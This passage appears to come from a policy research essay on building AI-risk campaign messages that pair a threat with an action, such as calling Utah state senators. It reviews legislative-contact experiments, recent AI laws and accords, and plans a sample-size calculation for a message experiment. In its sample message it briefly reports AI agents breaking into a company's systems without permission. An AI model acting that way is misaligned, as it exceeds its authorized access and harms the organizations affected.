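Some campaigns aim at other outcomes. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI and found that 57 percent thought it was advancing too fast. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a hostile critique, objects that the firm measured how well a claim about AI and jobs moved voters toward Democratic candidates. Such a test might help a party choose its slogans, but it doesn't necessarily measure support for AI regulation.

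ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, pays popular YouTube channels to cover the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. Sponsorship reaches more people, but view counts don't measure what viewers did afterwards.

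## Designing AI-risk messages that pair a threat with a feasible action

View counts don't measure whether viewers made a phone call afterwards, and most of the AI-risk messages that researchers have tested didn't include a request to call. Protection motivation theory suggests what a message with such a request should contain, but writers can't take the content from the nuclear studies because advanced AI differs from nuclear war on several of the theory's components.

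| Component | Nuclear war in the 1980s | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Most people pictured a disaster with obvious victims | Experts disagree about what could happen, and to whom |
| Likelihood | The missiles existed, and two cities had already burned | No AI catastrophe has happened, though smaller incidents have |
| Rewards of not acting | Some people felt safer with the weapons, but nobody used one at work | Many people use AI every day |
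| Response efficacy | One widely known demand, the freeze | Several competing demands |
| Self-efficacy | Most people could write a letter or make a call | The same |
| Response cost | Time and perhaps some awkwardness | The same, plus slower progress if the demand is a pause |

In the 1980s, most people who heard a speaker describe a burning city already believed nuclear war would be that bad, which may be why severity predicted so little in some nuclear studies. Messages about AI can probably do more to raise perceived severity. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, so a plain statement of what extinction means could still change some readers' minds. Messages could also raise perceived likelihood. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief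 executive of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, while some people in Engagious' focus groups found a catastrophe implausible until they heard about a real incident. A message about AI therefore probably needs to describe the threat before offering a remedy, even though an antinuclear speaker in 1985 could perhaps have started with the remedy.

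The rewards matter more for AI than they did for nuclear war. A student who relies on a chatbot may fully accept a warning and still want next year's model. That is a bigger obstacle to a pause, which would delay the next model, than to a rule about reporting accidents, which would leave her chatbot as it is. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He also reports that four in five want safety rules even if the rules slow development, but respondents don't have to give up anything when they answer a poll.

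In 1982, supporters of the nuclear freeze could state their demand in one word, but AI campaigns ask for many things. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the industry, but doesn't ask for a slowdown now. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* lists what Amodei wanted from Congress on November 30: compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, government power to halt a dangerous model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use their latest models to train new ones. Wiblin thinks Congress might agree more readily to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called for Anthropic to delay its sale of shares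 until Congress had created a licensing system, but Anthropic has since gone public without one.

Someone who hears all of these in one month may reasonably wonder which to ask for. Response efficacy is a belief about a particular action, so designers have to choose one for each message.

### Whether a call changes a vote

The best evidence that ordinary people can change how a politician votes comes from Michigan, where the legislature was considering a bill in 2011 to require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned some legislators to receive calls from constituents and others to receive none. A consulting firm telephoned people in the chosen districts, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office immediately. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage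 points more likely to vote for the bill.

Bergan (2015) adds that the researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and that the larger numbers worked no better than 22. But the Michigan legislature has only 148 seats, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference among the three. The effect was larger in an earlier trial in New Hampshire, where constituents' emails raised support for smoke-free workplace bills by an estimated 20 points (Bergan, *Contacting your legislator*).

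The script for callers in Michigan asked them to give their name and urge the legislator to support the bill, so they didn't need to know much. Expertise may make little difference anyway. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists explained bills or budget items to state legislators, and none had a detectable effect. One lobbyist, an unpaid advocate and disabled veteran, met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list to discuss bills for veterans. Those legislators publicly supported 13.5 percent of the bills he was to explain, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings, support was 26.7 percent, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which bills the staff member happened to be given.

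The veteran was explaining policy, and he could have been a constituent of at most one of those legislators. Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Yan, in which a call from an interest group's staff had no effect but calls from constituents may have had one. A campaign message should therefore ask people to say where they live and what they want, and it doesn't need to teach them machine learning first.

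An effect of 12 points would matter in a close vote. The Utah Senate has 29 members, and if calls to all of them worked as well as in Michigan, they would add on average

0.12 × 29 ≈ 3.5 votes,

enough to pass a bill that would otherwise get 12 of the 15 votes it needs. But Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are more publicized and more polarized. AI is now very well publicized, though Wiblin notes that Democratic and Republican voters feel roughly the same about it. Members of Congress also represent far more people than state legislators do, so neither trial says much about calls to Washington. And a call can't change a vote that never takes place.

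### What recent AI laws and promises show

Legislators have sometimes acted against the AI industry's wishes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. It also reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year even though CCIA, an association of technology companies, had asked him to veto it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

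States have also retreated on AI regulation. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new law drops many of the earlier act's safety and testing requirements.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed that the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent, the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. It also reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*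 (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill this year but plans to bring it back in the coming session.

These cases show that AI companies and the White House can each win or lose, but not how much constituents' calls affected the outcomes.

Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that from January Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any bill, and Wiblin points out that Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. On those figures, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act,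 is also hard to campaign for currently, because on November 19 its Democratic co-author published an outline of a new version without the full text. The new version would let stronger state laws stand, while the original would stop states from imposing duties like those in Fiefia's bill.

Employees of AI companies have also had trouble getting what they asked for. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28 and soon reached 1,171, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Two months later, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. These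 measures apply to each company's own models and don't give anyone a way to slow the whole industry, which the employees had wanted.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding". The latest news is from December 3, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. A campaigner can truthfully say that the companies have promised to act by set dates, but can't yet say whether they will.

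### One message in four versions

For a first message, a state legislature is a better target than Congress. Both trials that found an effect of contact from constituents involved state legislators, and the president can't veto a state law. The example message below uses Fiefia's bill. A campaign should send the message only after he has reintroduced the bill and a Senate vote is likely.

The message has four versions, which describe the threat either mildly or strongly, with or without an action.

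| Text | Versions that include it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face without permission. The head of Anthropic, an AI developer, puts the chance that AI's future goes 'really, really badly' at one in four. Experts disagree widely about the risk." | All four | Likelihood |
| "AI more capable than people could escape our control and do serious harm." | Mild threat | Severity |
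| "AI more capable than people could escape our control and kill everyone on Earth, including you and everyone you love." | Strong threat | Severity |
| "If you live in Utah, call your state senator and ask for a yes vote on the AI safety bill." | With action | Names the step and who takes it |
| "The call takes about three minutes, and you only need to give your name and town and say that you support the bill." | With action | Self-efficacy and response cost |
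| "Calls can work: in a Michigan experiment, state legislators whose constituents called them were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for an anti-bullying bill." | With action | Response efficacy (the call may change the vote) |
| "The Utah bill would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents, so officials would learn of problems sooner." | With action | Response efficacy (the law may reduce the danger) |
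| "AI companies train their models on specialized chips in large data centers. The models learn from vast amounts of text, images and computer code. The companies then adjust the models' behavior with further training, in which people or other models rate their answers. Most people use the finished models through a website or an app, where they type a request and get an answer within seconds. Programmers can also build the models into other software." | Without action | Fills the same space without offering a remedy |

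The mild and strong versions give the same facts about likelihood and differ only in severity. This should help to separate readers' judgments of severity and likelihood, though not perfectly. Readers of the strong version may find extinction harder to believe than "serious harm" and so judge it less likely. Some of Johanna's readers apparently lowered their estimates in this way when they found the frightening article less credible.

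The three minutes are a guess, and a campaigner should time some real calls before printing the figure. The Michigan sentence has better support, but it describes the effect of a group of people calling about a different subject, so it names that subject. If a message has room for only one kind of efficacy, Bigsby and Albarracín would recommend response efficacy.

The last sentence about the bill is the weakest part of the message. A reader might accept that her call will help to pass the bill and still doubt that a safety plan on a company's website will stop a machine smarter than its makers. No field experiment can settle that doubt. The sentence is limited to the claim that officials would learn of problems sooner, which is a realistic hope for a law about reporting.

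### False comfort, small steps and fear

Telling people that their action works might comfort them too much. A reader could make her call, feel that someone is now dealing with the problem and stop thinking about it. Frantz and colleagues' climate experiments provide slight evidence for this worry, since people who read efficacy messages rated the threat a little lower than other people did. A campaigner can reduce this risk by claiming no more than the evidence supports. The Michigan trial supports telling people "Your call can help to pass this bill", but no evidence supports telling them "Your call will keep your family safe".

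Admitting that a law has limits might lead fewer people to call, but in the studies Bigsby and Albarracín collected, even fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy had a small positive effect on average. Few studies have tested such appeals, probably because, as they note, researchers consider it unethical to lower people's sense of efficacy. Admitting a law's limits is also different from telling people that nothing they do will help.

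A related objection is that small actions replace larger ones. Someone who has made a three-minute call may feel that she has done her share and skip the committee hearing. Sandman and Valenti expected the opposite, that an easy first step would lead to harder ones. Either could happen, and a campaign that counts only calls could not tell which did. Suppose that of every 100 people who read a message with an action, 13 call and 2 go to the hearing, while of every 100 who read one without, 7 call and 4 go. Including the action has then gained 6 calls and lost 2 people at the hearing, which is a net loss if one person at the hearing is worth more than three calls.

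The objection that fear manipulates people is harder to answer in general. Bigsby and Albarracín list ethical concerns among the standing criticisms of fear appeals. But a frightening statement isn't manipulative just because it frightens. If extinction is a real possibility, describing it as "serious harm" also misleads readers, by understating the danger. One reasonable test is whether the message would still persuade a reader who knew everything the writer knows. The strong version mostly passes, since it includes the fact that experts disagree. The phrase "including you and everyone you love" does less well, because "everyone on Earth" already includes them and the phrase serves only to make the reader feel the loss. A campaigner who objects to this could cut the phrase and accept a weaker message.

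The same test applies to messages that raise hope rather than fear. An organization manipulates its supporters if it tells them their signatures are making a difference when it mainly wants their email addresses for fundraising.

Fear may also discourage action. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, concludes from earlier experiments that negative framing can shift public opinion but "drives down collective action". If that holds for AI, the strong version would make readers more worried but less likely to call, and a survey of attitudes would misleadingly suggest that it had worked.

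### An experiment with 3,136 people

The study should therefore measure whether people call. A computer would randomly assign Utah voters to the four versions of the message. Everyone would then see the same offer: "Would you like us to connect you to your state senator's office now?" The telephone system would record who reached the office. This copies the Michigan procedure and doesn't rely on people's memories or plans.

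Everyone in the experiment must get the offer, since people who had never heard of the bill could hardly call about it. The experiment can therefore show whether explaining the action increases calls, but not how much the offer itself increases them, and the offer may well have the larger effect. After *The Day After*, viewers called the toll-free number but sent few letters.

Witte's model predicts that the strong threat will help more when the message includes an action. The table gives invented percentages of people who call.

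| | Mild threat | Strong threat | Effect of the stronger threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without action | 7% | 7% | 0 points |
| With action | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

The quantity to test is the difference between the two effects, which is 6 − 0 = 6 points. On average 10 percent of people call, so the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30. Six points are 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 standard deviations.

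Let *n* be the number of people in each group. Measured in standard deviations, the average of one group has a variance of 1/*n*. The difference between the differences combines four such averages, so its standard error is √(4/*n*), or 2/√*n*. For 80 percent power, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors:

0.2 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*, so √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784.

Four groups of 784 make 3,136 participants. If a tenth of them called, each of Utah's 29 senators would receive about 11 calls, so before they accept, participants should know that the call is real.

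The plan depends heavily on how many people call. If the average were 2 percent instead of 10, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be 2.8 points, which is more than the average. Detecting a more believable difference of 1 point would take about 6,100 people in each group. The researchers should run a small pilot first and, if hardly anyone calls, switch to email, which also seemed to work in New Hampshire. An action that nearly everyone takes, such as signing Hine and Gifford's petition, would be just as useless for comparing messages.

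Even with enough callers, the interaction may be too small to find. In Frantz and colleagues' data, it explained 0.4 percent of the variation in intentions, which corresponds to a coefficient of about √0.004, or 0.06. Their messages shifted beliefs by about 0.21 standard deviations. If the stronger threat and the added action each shifted beliefs by that much, the difference between the differences would be only

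0.06 × 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.003 standard deviations.

No affordable experiment could detect that. These messages might shift beliefs more, and people who feel helpless about AI might react as Witte expects, but a null result would not refute her model.

The researchers should therefore register a simpler comparison as their main test, between everyone who read about the action and everyone who didn't. This is also the comparison campaigners most need. With 1,568 people in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, or 3 percentage points if 10 percent of people call.

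The researchers should ask about beliefs after the offer, so that the questions don't influence who calls. Separate questions should cover the danger's severity, its likelihood, whether the reader could make the call, whether calls affect votes and whether the law would reduce the danger. Two weeks later, the researchers could invite everyone to a hearing or a local meeting and record who comes. To learn whether small steps replace larger ones, they should compare attendance among the four original groups, because comparing callers with everyone else would mostly reflect people's existing interest in politics.
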